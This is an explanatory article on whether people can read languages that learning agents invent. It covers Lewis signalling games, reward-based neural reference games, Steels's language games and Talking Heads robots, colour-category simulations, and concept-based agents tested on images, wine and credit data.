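# Can people read the languages that learning agents invent? Grounded symbols, language games and neural agents

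## Invented languages and what it means to read one

Emergent communication is signalling that artificial agents develop themselves because a task requires it, with no code given in advance. An agent is a program or robot that perceives, acts and learns from the results. Two research traditions study emergent communication. The older one goes back to Luc Steels, who in the 1990s had pairs of agents from a population name things in a scene both could perceive, then keep or change their words depending on how the exchange went. Steels called these exchanges language games. The newer tradition, which grew quickly after 2016, works with neural agents. A neural network computes what each agent does, and the agents are trained mostly by rewarding success in a shared task.

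Neural agents often succeed with messages that people cannot interpret. This is a problem because communication between agents and people is part of a fundamental goal of the reward-based work, according to *Emergent Language*, a review of 181 publications by Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024). They also warn that encouraging agents to communicate can produce gibberish that helps with the task but lacks the intended properties of natural language.

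Much of the work with neural agents uses a reference game, in which a speaker sends a message and a listener must pick out the object the speaker is referring to. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe a typical one. The speaker network receives two photographs, one of a dog and one of a car, with the car marked as the target. It sends one symbol from a fixed alphabet. The listener network receives the symbol and the same photographs in random order, so it cannot use their position to identify the target. If it picks the car, both agents receive a reward. They then repeat the game with other photographs, drawn from about 500 categories. The symbols have no meaning at the start, and nobody assigns them one.

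### Two perfect codes

The game comes from the work of the philosopher David Lewis. His 1969 book *Convention* took up the old puzzle of how language could rest on convention, as it seems to, when nobody could have agreed on the first words without already having words. Lewis answered that conventions don't require agreement. They can arise wherever people face a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose and more than one combination of choices works. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and it matters little which. Lewis considered the choice of a language to be a coordination problem too.

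In his signalling game, a speaker sees which of several states the world is in and sends a signal. A listener sees only the signal and acts. Each state has one right act, and both players gain if the listener performs it. *Learning to signal*, by Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, analyses the smallest interesting case, with two states and two signals, A and B. If the states are "the target is the dog" and "the target is the car", there are two perfect codes.

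| | Signal for the dog | Signal for the car | Listener's choice on A | Listener's choice on B | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | A | B | dog | car | all |
| Code 2 | B | A | car | dog | all |

The speaker has four possible rules (A or B for the dog, A or B for the car) and the listener also has four, which makes sixteen combinations. Only the two in the table win every game. Two others lose every game, and the remaining twelve win half the time if the dog and the car come up equally often. Shearer notes in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* that a game with N states and N signals has N! perfect codes, so there are 120 for five objects and more than 3.6 million for ten.

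Now suppose that the two signals are the English words "dog" and "car". One code uses them as English speakers do. The other uses "dog" for the car and "car" for the dog, and it earns exactly the same reward. The readability problem arises because reward depends on consistency between speaker and listener, and any consistent assignment will do. A person would choose one code out of the 120, or the 3.6 million, but nothing in the game leads the agents to that one.

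Lewis built this indifference into his definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a regularity is a Lewisian convention only if some incompatible regularity would have served as well, and only if the participants know this about each other. The second condition looks too strong for simple agents, and some philosophers think it is too strong for people. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their speech is still conventional, because the arbitrariness lies in their situation rather than in their beliefs. Burge's version is the one that fits artificial agents. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how Brian Skyrms later removed the need for reasoning by replacing Lewis's rational choice with natural selection or simple learning.

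### How reward settles on a code

Argiento and colleagues study a learning rule simple enough to run by hand. The speaker keeps one urn for each object, which starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The listener keeps one urn for each signal, which starts with one "dog" ball and one "car" ball. When the car is the target, the speaker draws a ball from the car urn and sends the letter on it. The listener draws from the urn for that letter and picks the object on the ball. If the listener picks the target, both players return their ball to its urn and add another of the same kind. Otherwise, they only return the balls.

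Say that in the first game the target is the car, the speaker draws A and the listener draws "car". The speaker's car urn now holds two A balls and one B, so the probability of sending A for the car has risen from 1/2 to 2/3. The listener's A urn has shifted towards "car" by the same amount. Code 2 now has a small lead by luck, which makes further wins with Code 2 more likely. Argiento and colleagues proved that, if both objects come up equally often, the share of games won tends to 100% with probability 1, and the pair is equally likely to end with either code. Different starting contents change those odds, but the pair still ends with one of the two codes. Shearer notes that in larger games the same rule can get stuck with several objects sharing one signal.

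People behave in a broadly similar way. In *David Lewis in the Lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues (2015) had small groups play Lewis's game. The groups quickly developed signal conventions without explicit agreement, but did so less reliably when there were more than two states or when some states were more common than others.

A neural agent has weights in place of urns. In the set-up that Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, describe, the speaker network turns what it perceives into a probability for each possible message and draws one message at random according to those probabilities. The listener does the same with its possible actions. The reward is 1 if the listener solves the task and 0 if not. The training algorithm then changes the speaker's weights θ by

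Δθ = η (R − b) ∇ log π(m | x)

where π(m | x) is the probability that the speaker sends message m on perceiving x, and the gradient ∇ log π(m | x) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. R is the reward, b is the average reward over recent games (a common addition that steadies learning), and η sets the size of the step. In plain words, a choice followed by success becomes more probable. If the pair currently wins half its games, a win counts as +0.5 and pushes the probability of the chosen symbol up, while a loss counts as −0.5 and pushes it down.

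No term in this formula refers to English or to how a person would sort the photographs. Rita and colleagues advise researchers to reward only communicative success, without any human prior, to see which features of language arise from the task. This is sensible advice for studying language evolution. It also means that if people can read the resulting code, something other than the reward must have made it readable.

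The pair's success does not even guarantee that other agents can follow the code. Suppose two pairs train separately, and one arrives at Code 1 and the other at Code 2. Each pair wins every game, but if they exchange listeners, both lose every game. Conventionality, which some papers call coherence, is the degree to which different agents use the same symbol for the same thing in the same situation. Between the two speakers here, it is zero. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) compared neural agents that learned partly by imitation with agents that did not. The agents without imitation had the highest success in three of four settings but significantly lower conventionality.

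Like the exchanged listener, a person who joins the game brings a code formed somewhere else. High conventionality helps this person because they have to learn only one code instead of one for each agent, but it does not bring that code any closer to English.

### Decodable, inspectable, understood on sight

How serious the problem is depends on what reading amounts to, and the word covers at least three different achievements.

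A message is decodable if an observer with enough recorded examples can work out which message goes with which situation. In one game with longer messages, described by Lazaridou and Baroni, the agents' expression for pizza was 5261 2250 5211. Analysts worked out that 5261 goes with food, 2250 with baked food and 5211 with pizzas. They can't always expect messages to break down this neatly. Lazaridou and Baroni compare the job to linguistic fieldwork among aliens, because the analyst does not know where one "word" stops and the next begins, or whether a symbol is used the same way in different contexts.

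A message is inspectable if a person can look up the meaning that an agent has stored for it and state that meaning in terms people understand. For example, anyone who opens the listener's A urn and finds 900 "car" balls and three "dog" balls can tell that A means "car" to that listener, without watching any games. This works because the balls have labels that people understand. A neural speaker has no such labelled store, since its language, as Rita and colleagues point out, is only implicit in the network's weights.

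A message is understood on sight if a person who has not studied the code grasps it. The English word "car", sent to refer to the car, meets this standard, as do most messages in reference games between people. *Reasoning in Reference Games* defines these games as signalling games whose signals already have a conventionally recognised meaning. The signals in Lewis's game have no such meaning at the start.

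These achievements can easily occur separately. The urn players' code can be inspected, but nothing about the letter A would suggest a car to a stranger. An analyst with a complete record of the games played by a pair of neural networks may be able to decode every message without learning how either network stores the code.

### What "grounded" can mean

A short dictionary, with entries such as A for car and B for dog, is enough to read an invented language only if the agents' symbols stand for things like cars and dogs and differ from our words only in the choice of label. Whether they stand for such things is a question about grounding, the connection between a symbol and what an agent perceives or does.

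The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in 1990 and restated it in *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (Harnad, 2002). A computer can manipulate symbols by rules so that people can interpret the results systematically, but the symbols' meanings "reside in the heads of outside interpreters", not in the symbols themselves. Connecting symbols to further symbols does not help, because those need meanings too. Harnad proposes tying some symbols to the traces that objects leave on the system's own sensors, using the system's ability to sort those traces into categories.

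Harnad describes a creature that lives among mushrooms and toadstools. Eating them sometimes nourishes it and sometimes makes it sick, so it learns to tell them apart by their looks. It can then give each kind an arbitrary name. Its categories are limited by what it can sense and the consequences it experiences. If a rare toadstool looked just like the edible mushroom and harmed only the eater's great-grandchildren, the creature would give it the name for "edible" and could never discover the error. Harnad also holds, against Wittgenstein, that such a private vocabulary needs no community, although a solitary creature would have little use for it.

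A symbol can therefore be grounded for one agent and mean nothing to anyone else. Researchers who call a symbol "grounded" may be referring to any of three conditions.

The weakest is a connection to input: the agent's use of the symbol depends on what it perceives. A neural speaker that computes its messages from photographs meets this condition almost by construction, as long as it does not ignore them. But the symbol may track something very odd. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that agents could win the game with 500 categories by comparing the average brightness of patches in the two images, which might take only two symbols. Trained agents have in fact communicated nearly as well about random noise as about photographs. Zhang (2024), in *A Combinatorial Approach to Neural Emergent Communication*, likewise argues that success in games of this type typically needs only one or two symbols.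 The listener can see the candidates, so the message only needs to distinguish between them, without identifying what either one is.

A symbol may also connect to categories that the agents share, so that speaker and listener, or a whole population, sort things into the same groups and use the same symbol for each group. This is a somewhat stronger requirement than conventionality on the objects at hand. Suppose that in the training set every red thing is round and every round thing is red. One agent may use A for red things and another may use it for round things. They will agree on every training object but disagree on whether A applies to a red square.

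The most demanding condition is that a symbol connects to a category people share, such as dog, food or red. A person who has learned what such a symbol stands for can apply it correctly to new cases. Agents may share categories with each other and still fail this test. *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment* (2024) describes neural agents that lost any meaningful sense of variation within a category, such as the differences a person would see between two avocados. A symbol that tracks the brightness of a patch also fails, because the analyst can list the photographs that go with it but has no word to label them.

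Meeting this last condition makes it possible to write a dictionary for the language. A reader still needs that dictionary to understand a message, for example an entry saying that A means car. The question is then whether connecting symbols to what agents perceive, or to categories the agents share with each other, also connects them to categories that people share.

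## How language games produce a shared vocabulary

Language games offer a good test because the agents start without words or categories and build both from what they perceive. Researchers can also inspect what an agent has stored in its memory. The fullest account is *The Talking Heads experiment* (Steels, 2015), a book that first circulated in 1999, when the robots it describes were on public show in Antwerp.

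### One game, step by step

The robots played a guessing game in which two agents looked at coloured shapes on a whiteboard and the hearer had to work out which shape the speaker meant. One of Steels's example scenes has a triangle at the lower left and a rectangle at the upper right, both the same shade of grey.

A control program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer. The speaker's camera moves until it shows a part of the board with at least two clearly separate shapes. The hearer's camera turns to the same part, and the speaker chooses one shape as the topic, here the triangle.

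Each agent then measures the shapes through its sensor channels. A sensor channel is one measured quantity, such as horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. The triangle has values of 0.35 for horizontal position, 0.40 for vertical position and 0.33 for greyness. The rectangle has 0.70, 0.85 and 0.33.

The speaker now needs a category that covers the triangle but not the rectangle. Greyness doesn't distinguish them because both shapes have the same value. "Vertical position below 0.5" does, and a person would call it "lower". The speaker searches its memory for words linked to this category and sends the one with the highest score. If it finds none, it makes one up from random syllables, such as *lu*, and stores it.

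The hearer looks up *lu*. In an early game it finds nothing, so the game fails and the speaker points at the triangle. These robots have no arms, so they point by aiming the camera. The hearer then searches for a category of its own that separates the triangle from the rectangle, and stores *lu* with it. In a later game, the hearer applies its stored category for *lu* to the shapes in view and points at the one that fits. The game succeeds if that shape is the triangle.

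Finally, both agents adjust the scores of their links between words and categories. After a success, each raises the score of the link it used and lowers the scores of competing links. After a wrong guess, each lowers the score of the link it used.

Researchers often call this route the semiotic cycle. It runs from object to image to category to word in the speaker, and back again in the hearer. Steels draws it as a "semiotic square" with these four at the corners. An agent can get from the word to the object only through a category and an image.

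The two agents share only the word and the object. Their images and categories are private, and no step of the game compares them. In the scene above, the triangle is to the left of the rectangle as well as below it, so the hearer could have stored *lu* as "left". The speaker would go on using it for "lower", and every game with this scene would succeed. The mismatch becomes apparent only when a scene has, for example, several shapes on the left and the speaker uses *lu* for the lowest. The hearer then can't tell which one to choose. After the speaker points to the right shape, the hearer stores "lower" as a second meaning of *lu*, and the two meanings compete.

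If everything low on the board were also on the left, the agents would never discover the difference. Steels compares them to a colour-blind person at a traffic light, who stops when the top lamp is lit while everyone else stops for red.

### Two words for one object

Private categories make it hard to see how a population settles on its words, so Steels also studied a simpler naming game. In this game, all agents start with the same categories, and after a failure the speaker gives the hearer the meaning directly, so the agents only have to agree on the words.

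Suppose agents A, B and C all know two words for the same object, *tolu* and *miga*, because two agents independently invented a word for it. Each agent keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each word, and a speaker sends the word with the higher score. Since every hearer knows both words, every game succeeds. The speaker and hearer then add 0.1 to the score of the word just used and subtract 0.1 from the other word's score, a step known as lateral inhibition. *Coordinating perceptually grounded categories through language* (Steels and Belpaeme, 2005) used this rule and these amounts in simulations of colour naming.

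| Game | Word sent | A: *tolu* / *miga* | B: *tolu* / *miga* | C: *tolu* / *miga* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.6 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.6 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| 1: A speaks to B | *tolu* | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.6 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| 2: B speaks to C | *tolu* | 0.7 / 0.3 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| 3: C speaks to A | *tolu* | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.7 / 0.4 | 0.6 / 0.3 |

At the start, two of the three agents prefer *miga*. B switches to *tolu* after hearing it once, then passes it on to C. Nobody sends *miga* after game 2, so its scores can only fall. The outcome depended on who happened to speak first. If B and then C had spoken to A, the same rule would have made *miga* the shared word.

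The urn players in Lewis's game settled on a code through similar feedback between success and use, but no balls were ever removed from their urns. Here, the losing word loses points in every game, and this difference seems to matter a good deal. According to *The Emergence and Evolution of Linguistic Structure* (Steels, 2005), the best rule found so far applies lateral inhibition after a success and lowers the word's score after a failure.

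Larger populations behave like the three agents, but more slowly. In Steels's simulations, five agents with five meanings agreed on every word within 250 games. Twenty agents with twenty meanings understood each other in over 95% of games after about 5,000 games, and in practically all of them after about 10,000. Agreement on which word to use came later than understanding, because an agent can understand a word it would not choose itself, just as a British speaker who says "pavement" also understands "sidewalk". Once every agent understands every word in use, no game fails, and the less common words continue to disappear only because agents use the others more often.

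The vocabulary can also persist after the agents that made it are replaced. Every 1,000 games, Steels replaced one of twenty agents with a newcomer that knew no words. After nine replacements, the vocabulary was unchanged. When he replaced an agent every 100 games, the success rate fell because newcomers had less time to learn.

*Sharp Transition towards Shared Vocabularies in Multi-Agent Systems* (Baronchelli and colleagues, 2006) simplified the naming game by removing the scores. Each agent keeps only a list of words for an object. After a failure, the hearer adds the word to its list, and after a success, both agents delete every word except the one that worked. The population still reaches a single word, and the number of games it needs grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of agents. A population four times as large therefore needs about eight times as many games, or twice as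 many per agent. This suggests that the naming game can work without scores, which Steels had listed as essential, as long as success eliminates rival words in some way.

In *How to Reach Linguistic Consensus*, De Vylder and Tuyls proved that a population in their model of the naming game ends up with one common language, even though each agent has heard only a limited sample of what the others say. Their proof does not cover the guessing game, in which agents must form the categories that words stand for as well as agree on the words.

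### The Talking Heads

The Talking Heads experiment ran the whole guessing game on robots. Each robot consisted of a camera on a motorised mount, a loudspeaker and a computer. The agents were programs that travelled over the internet between robots in Antwerp, Brussels and Paris. Two agents at a time took over the cameras at a site to play. Members of the public could create agents through a website, send them on tours and teach them words.

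The agents started without any distinctions, not even left and right. To form one, an agent divides the range of a sensor channel in half. Horizontal position, for example, becomes one category from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0.5 to 1. The agent can halve each of these again if it needs finer distinctions. Steels calls the resulting branching structure a discrimination tree. When the agent fails to tell a topic from its surroundings, it grows new branches more or less at random, and it prunes branches that prove to be of little use.

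Steels tested in simulation whether such trees fit the agent's surroundings. One agent saw only rectangles of a single shade of grey. Its trees for height, width and area grew, but its tree for greyness did not. Its tree for the share of the bounding box that a shape fills did not grow either, because that share is 1 for every rectangle. When Steels added circles and triangles and varied the shades, both of these trees began to grow. The categories thus reflect both the channels that the designers supplied and the differences that the agent has met.

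The public experiment began badly. In late June 1999 Steels reported to his colleagues that the robots were mistaking patches of reflected light for objects, that their pointing was inaccurate and that some scenes would have been too hard for human players. The team then found that hearers were misidentifying the shape the speaker pointed at, so the feedback after failures was wrong. The vocabulary had been deteriorating, but a usable one began to form within about a day after the team fixed this and other errors and simplified the scenes. This was an accident rather than a controlled test, but it fits Steels's claim that agents can't converge without feedback.

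Over four months the agents played 400,000 games, and the population grew to just under 2,000. For most of the first 200,000 games, communication succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. In a scene with three shapes, a random guess would succeed a third of the time. The agents created 8,000 words and 500 concepts, but most of the words were short-lived. About 100 formed a core vocabulary, and eight of these accounted for roughly 80% of use. Steels regrets that keeping the installation running left too little time to collect and analyse data properly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the method keeps working despite poor lighting, breakdowns and a steady flow of new agents than of how well it works.

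Smaller, more closely observed experiments showed more clearly what the agents meant by their words. In one, the word *va* had three stable meanings by about game 1,000. Depending on the agent, it meant a range of low values on the red channel, a narrow range on the blue channel or a band of vertical positions. All three meanings picked out the same object, so the agents communicated successfully even though they meant different things by the word. Around game 3,000, a new scene appeared in which vertical position no longer singled out the object. That meaning disappeared, and the one based on red took over. In a separate run, ten agents told objects apart in nearly every attempt, but their agreement on how to categorise the same object rose only to about 75%. Steels sees no reason to expect more agreement, since several categories often distinguish the same object.

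Physical robots have since played the naming game too. In this grounded naming game, each robot has to build its own internal representation of an object rather than being given the meaning. It then attaches a name to that representation, and the robots still arrive at names that work.

### Colour categories with and without talk

In the Talking Heads experiment, agents formed their categories and their words together, so we can't tell from it whether they would have arrived at matching categories without talking, simply because they had similar cameras and looked at similar things. If they would have, robots with human-like senses in human surroundings might also come to share our categories, and would only need to learn our labels. Steels and Belpaeme tested this idea with simulated agents and colours.

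Their agents saw 1,269 Munsell chips, standard colour samples that anthropologists also use to study colour words. In each game an agent had to tell one chip from three others. All agents perceived colour in exactly the same way, as a point x in a three-dimensional space that approximates human colour perception. The dimensions are lightness, red to green, and yellow to blue.

A category in this study is a small neural network that responds strongly to some region of the colour space. Each of its units j has a centre m, and responds less the further a colour lies from that centre:

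z_j(x) = exp(−½ Σ_i ((x_i − m_ji) / σ)²)

Here i runs over the three dimensions, and σ, which Steels and Belpaeme set to 10, determines how quickly the response falls with distance. A colour at a unit's centre gives a response of 1, a colour 10 units away gives 0.61 and one 20 units away gives 0.14. The response of the whole category is the weighted sum of its units' responses, y(x) = Σ_j w_j z_j(x). An agent assigns a colour to the category that responds most strongly. Several units can cover an irregular region, so a category such as red need not be a sphere centred on one ideal red.

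If an agent puts the target chip in a category that none of the other three chips falls into, it passes the test and strengthens that category. If it fails, it either creates a new category centred on the target or adds a unit to the best-matching existing category. Units that the agent doesn't use slowly fade.

Steels and Belpaeme compared agents that only sorted colours with agents that also played the guessing game. In the second group, categories that led to successful communication grew stronger. They also ran versions in which categories stayed fixed during an agent's life but passed, with random mutations, from the more successful agents to the next generation. They compared the results using category variance, the average distance between two agents' category sets, which is 0 when the sets are identical. Variance also falls when agents have more categories, so it is more reliable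 for ranking the conditions than for calculating how many times better one is than another.

| How agents acquired categories | Variance within a population | Variance between populations |
|---|---|---|
| Learning, without talk | 9.22–9.83 | 10.14–11.25 |
| Learning, with talk | 0.30–0.55 | 3.83–6.08 |
| Inheritance, without talk | 0.05–0.40 | 3.67–6.26 |

Agents that learned without talking became almost perfect at telling colours apart, but their categories did not match. Members of one population differed from each other nearly as much as from members of another. Agents that talked ended up with very similar categories and succeeded in about 90% of guessing games. As with words in the naming game, categories that help an agent to be understood survive, while those that lead to misunderstandings tend to die out. Inheritance also produced matching categories, because the descendants of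 a few successful agents took over the population, but this took many generations.

The right-hand column matters more for human readers. Two populations that had no contact developed different colour categories, even though they had the same eyes, chips and rules. A person is like a member of another population, but with somewhat different eyes as well.

Steels and Belpaeme also tested whether colours from the real world would lead all agents to the same categories, since random selections of Munsell chips may have been too artificial. They took 25,000 pixels from photographs of animals, plants and landscapes, and another 25,000 from photographs of streets and buildings. Agents that grouped these colours without talking agreed more with each other. With a standard clustering method, their category variance was about half that for evenly spread colours. But their categories were only slightly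 closer to human ones, with a correlation of 0.615 for the natural scenes and 0.580 for the urban ones, against 0.562 for random colours.

In one of the comments printed alongside the article, David Bimler pointed out that languages across the world divide up colours in broadly similar ways, even when their speakers have had little contact, but separate populations of simulated agents did not. He suggested that the shape of human colour space, which bulges in some directions, might supply natural anchors for categories. He also argued that the guessing game omits part of what language conveys. People who can't distinguish red from green judge samples of the two to be very similar, but still know that the colours are opposites. They must have learned this from other speakers, and a game that only matches names to chips can't teach it.

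Steels and Belpaeme had conceded part of the first point in their article, where they wrote that explaining the similarities between human languages would require further constraints from physiology, surroundings and culture. They presented their results as advice for designing robots and took no side on how people acquire colours. Their simulations also count against a simple version of Bimler's proposal, since every agent used a colour space modelled on human vision and the populations still diverged. The article did not test the combination Bimler had in mind, in which realistic colours, human physiology and talk act together. The objection about opposites seems harder to answer, because an agent could use "red" and "green" correctly in every guessing game and still lack any human speaker's knowledge that the two are opposites.

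### What a person could read

In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning*, Lazaridou, Pham and Baroni (2016) proposed similar games for neural agents and discussed the Talking Heads experiment. They wrote that two robots, left free to interact, had developed a language "bearing little resemblance to natural language". They concluded that agents meant to talk with people would need some connection to natural language from outside the game.

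Steels's own record supports them only in part. The eight most common words in the 1999 experiment were *gorewa* for top, *down* for bottom, *wogglesplat* for left, *sesubipu* for right, *rouge* for red, *kazozo* for green, *wegirira* for blue and *empty* for light. Most of these words are strange, and the agents had no grammar for combining them, but their meanings are among the most ordinary in any human language. The description of two robots left to themselves is also inaccurate, since hundreds of agents took turns using the robots and people taught the agents some of their words.

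A stranger would understand very little of this vocabulary on sight. *Down* and *rouge* have their usual meanings, but *empty* would mislead an English speaker. Even a familiar word may not keep its usual meaning, because the people who taught the agents could not see which category an agent attached to a new word. During the 1999 experiment, the main meaning of the French word *droite* changed from "to the right" to "at the bottom" and then to "far to the right".

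A patient person could decode the language. The website showed users the scene, the word and the shape it referred to, but deliberately hid the meaning so that they would have to learn the language themselves. Steels reports that almost everyone who spent some time with the robots tried to work out their language or teach them words. As with the agents' own learning, a word's success did not show that all the agents meant the same thing by it. Someone who had watched *va* succeed for 1,000 games could have written "low on the red channel" in their dictionary and been wrong about what many of the agents meant.

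Researchers could see more, because they could inspect each agent's stored words and categories directly. A person who reads an entry linking *wogglesplat* to horizontal positions from 0 to 0.25 can tell what the word means to that agent, even for scenes that have never come up. Describing the population's language takes many such entries, since agents can differ without noticing. Some words have no everyday equivalent, such as Steels's example *malewina*, which meant something at the top, at the extreme left and with little red in it. The colour categories of Steels and Belpaeme's agents are even harder to put into words, although a person can see what they cover on a colour chart.

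The meanings of the most common Talking Heads words were easy to state in English, largely because of the designers' choices. The designers gave the agents separate channels for horizontal position, vertical position and individual colours, so the agents invented their own categories from measurements that already had human names. After complicated scenes led to poor results, the designers switched to arrangements with clear examples of up, down, left, right and different colours.

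## Word meanings built from named sensor channels

The Talking Heads agents had a few channels and formed categories by halving the channels' ranges. Botoko Ekila, Nevens and colleagues (2024), in *Decentralised Emergence of Robust and Adaptive Linguistic Conventions*, designed agents that can play the same kind of game with any table of continuous measurements, whether its rows describe objects in a picture, wines or card payments. They call the resulting vocabulary human-interpretable. They also ran the same agents on data with and without familiar column names, which helps to separate the game's contribution to readability from the designers'.

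### What an agent stores

For each word, an agent stores a form (such as *zapose*), a concept (what the word means to that agent), and a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how well the word has worked.

The concept consists of three numbers for every sensor channel. The mean μ is the typical value on that channel, the standard deviation σ measures how far values tend to lie from the mean, and the weight ω, between 0 and 1, is how much the channel matters to the word. An agent with 11 channels therefore stores 33 numbers per concept, but a reader can ignore every channel whose weight has fallen to zero. *From Continuous Observations to Symbolic Concepts* (Nevens, Van Eecke and Beuls, 2020) developed this format for an agent that learns words from a tutor, whereas the agents here invent their own words without one.

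To see how well a concept c fits an object x, an agent computes

sim(c, x) = Σ_i (ω_i / Σ_k ω_k) · exp(−|x_i − μ_i| / σ_i)

The first factor is channel i's share of the total weight. The second factor compares the object with the concept on that channel. It is 1 if the object has exactly the typical value and shrinks as the object's distance from that value, measured in standard deviations, grows. The result lies between 0 and 1.

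The speaker must also consider the other objects in the scene. A word's discriminative power is its similarity to the topic minus its similarity to whichever other object fits it best. For each word with positive discriminative power, the speaker multiplies that power by the word's score, then sends the word with the highest product. The neural agents in *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* use a similar difference to choose their symbols.

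*Zapose* comes from one agent's vocabulary in the wine experiment. After a million games, the word had a score of 1.0, and only the residual sugar channel still had any weight. Its mean was 0.137 and its standard deviation 0.012, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a single channel, the formula reduces to one exponential.

| Wine | Residual sugar | Distance from the mean | Similarity to *zapose* |
|---|---|---|---|
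| P | 0.137 | none | 1 |
| Q | 0.149 | 1 standard deviation | e⁻¹ = 0.368 |
| R | 0.161 | 2 standard deviations | e⁻² = 0.135 |

If the scene contains these three wines and P is the topic, the discriminative power of *zapose* is 1 − 0.368 = 0.632. If a very sweet wine replaces P and Q becomes the topic, the word's discriminative power falls to 0.368 − 0.135 = 0.233. This is still positive, so the speaker can use *zapose* for Q if it has no better word. The listener points at whichever object is most similar to its own concept for the word, so it would probably choose Q.

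Botoko Ekila and colleagues convert the mean stored for *zapose* to 12.34 grams of sugar per litre and translate the word as "medium sweet". But the agents use *zapose* for the wine whose sugar content is closest to that value, which could be a very sweet wine if all the wines in the scene are very sweet. Someone reading the message therefore needs to know which wines are in the scene as well as the word's definition.

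### How the numbers change

When no word in its memory distinguishes the topic, the speaker invents one with a starting score of 0.5. For each channel, it stores the topic's value as the mean, with a standard deviation of 0.01 and a weight of 0.5. At this stage the word roughly means "something just like this on every channel". When a listener hears an unknown word, the speaker points to the topic, and the listener creates its own entry in the same way from its own measurements.

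After a successful game, both agents add 0.1 to the score of the word they used. They also lower the scores of the other words that would have distinguished the topic, by 0.02 times the similarity between the two concepts. For concepts q and r, that similarity is

sim(q, r) = Σ_i (1 − H_i) · (1 − |w_i^q − w_i^r|) · (w_i^q + w_i^r) / 2

Here w_i is a channel's share of its concept's total weight. H_i, the Hellinger distance, is 0 if the two concepts have the same mean and standard deviation on channel i, and approaches 1 as their ranges stop overlapping. Two identical concepts have a similarity of 1, so a perfect synonym loses the full 0.02. A word about alcohol that happened to fit the same wine as *zapose* loses almost nothing. This penalty is smaller than the naming game's flat deduction of 0.1 because the agents here need to keep words for both sugar and alcohol, either of which they may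 need in the next scene.

If the listener points at the wrong object, both agents subtract 0.1 from the word's score. If the listener doesn't know the word, only the speaker subtracts 0.1.

Agents also update their concepts. After a success, both agents add the topic's values to the running means and standard deviations of the word they used. After a wrong guess, only the listener does. If an agent first meets a word with a wine that measures 0.120 on one channel, and then with a wine that measures 0.150, the word's mean on that channel moves to 0.135. Later examples have less and less effect.

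The weights decide how many channels a reader will have to consider. An agent first finds the channels that would single out the topic on their own. It then looks at every combination of channels that includes these and picks the one with the greatest discriminative power. Channels in that combination gain weight and the others lose it, according to

ω = 1 / (1 + e^(−k/2))

where k starts at 0, rises by 1 when the channel belongs to the chosen combination and falls by 5 when it does not. One inclusion thus raises a new channel's weight from 0.50 to 0.62, while one exclusion cuts it to 0.08. To gain weight in the long run, a channel has to belong to the best combination in more than five out of six updates. Few channels are likely to manage this, which helps to explain how an agent with 11 channels ended up with a word about sugar alone.

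### A million games on three kinds of data

Each population had 10 agents and played a million games, with 3 to 10 objects in each scene. Botoko Ekila and colleagues then tested the agents on objects that had not appeared in training, and averaged the results over 10 runs.

| Data | Channels | Success | Conventionality | Words in use per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR: 85,000 images of simple 3D shapes | 20 visual measurements, such as area and colour | 99.65% | 93.86% | 47 |
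| WINE: 4,898 wine samples | 11 physical and chemical measurements | 99.74% | 88.67% | 53 |
| CREDIT: 284,807 card transactions | 28 abstract components | 99.67% | 87.72% | 51 |

Conventionality here is the share of games in which the listener would have chosen the same word if it had been the speaker. As in the naming game, it rose more slowly than success. On the CLEVR images, success reached about 90% after 50,000 games, but conventionality took most of the million games to reach that level. Each agent's vocabulary grew to about 90 words and then shrank as the agents stopped using the less useful ones.

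A further experiment tested whether agents rely on accidental patterns in their training data, such as every red thing being round. In the training scenes, all cubes were grey, blue, brown or yellow, and all cylinders were red, green, purple or cyan. In one set of test scenes, the two groups of colours were swapped. The agents succeeded 99.62% of the time with the swapped colours and 99.63% without the swap, and conventionality did not fall. The words therefore did not depend on that link between colour and shape. The evidence would be stronger if Botoko Ekila and colleagues had reported which words the agents used in the test, since words for size or position would still work after the swap.

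The agents also kept their old words when they moved to new material. One population learned to talk about CLEVR objects and then played a million games about wine. When it returned to CLEVR, it succeeded in 99.60% of games, compared with 99.61% before. Each word has its own entry, so learning wine words hardly disturbs the others. A dictionary compiled before the move would have remained usable.

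### Agents that sense the world differently

People don't perceive objects through the same channels as these agents, so the runs in which the agents differed are particularly relevant to human readers. All of those runs used CLEVR.

| Condition | Success | Conventionality | Words in use per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agents have the same 19 channels | 99.66% | 93.75% | 46 |
| Each has its own random 19 of 20 | 98.47% | 89.73% | 48 |
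| All agents have the same 10 channels | 99.60% | 92.82% | 47 |
| Each has its own random 10 of 20 | 85.55% | 59.00% | 53 |
| Each loses 1 random channel halfway through | 98.31% | 90.15% | 47 |
| Each loses 10 random channels halfway through | 89.95% | 66.61% | 48 |
| Constant errors, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.62% | 93.48% | 47 |
| Constant errors, standard deviation 1 | 99.61% | 93.73% | 46 |
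| New errors in every game, standard deviation 0.1 | 98.40% | 82.65% | 48 |
| New errors in every game, standard deviation 1 | 87.04% | 46.58% | 49 |

Ten channels are enough when all agents have the same ten. When each agent has its own random ten, two agents share only five on average, and success drops by 14 percentage points. Conventionality drops by 34 points, because agents prefer words that suit their own sensors. The agents still understand each other in most games. For example, an agent that can't measure area can define an area word by width and height. It can then use the word successfully with an agent that does measure area, even though their meanings for the word share no channels.

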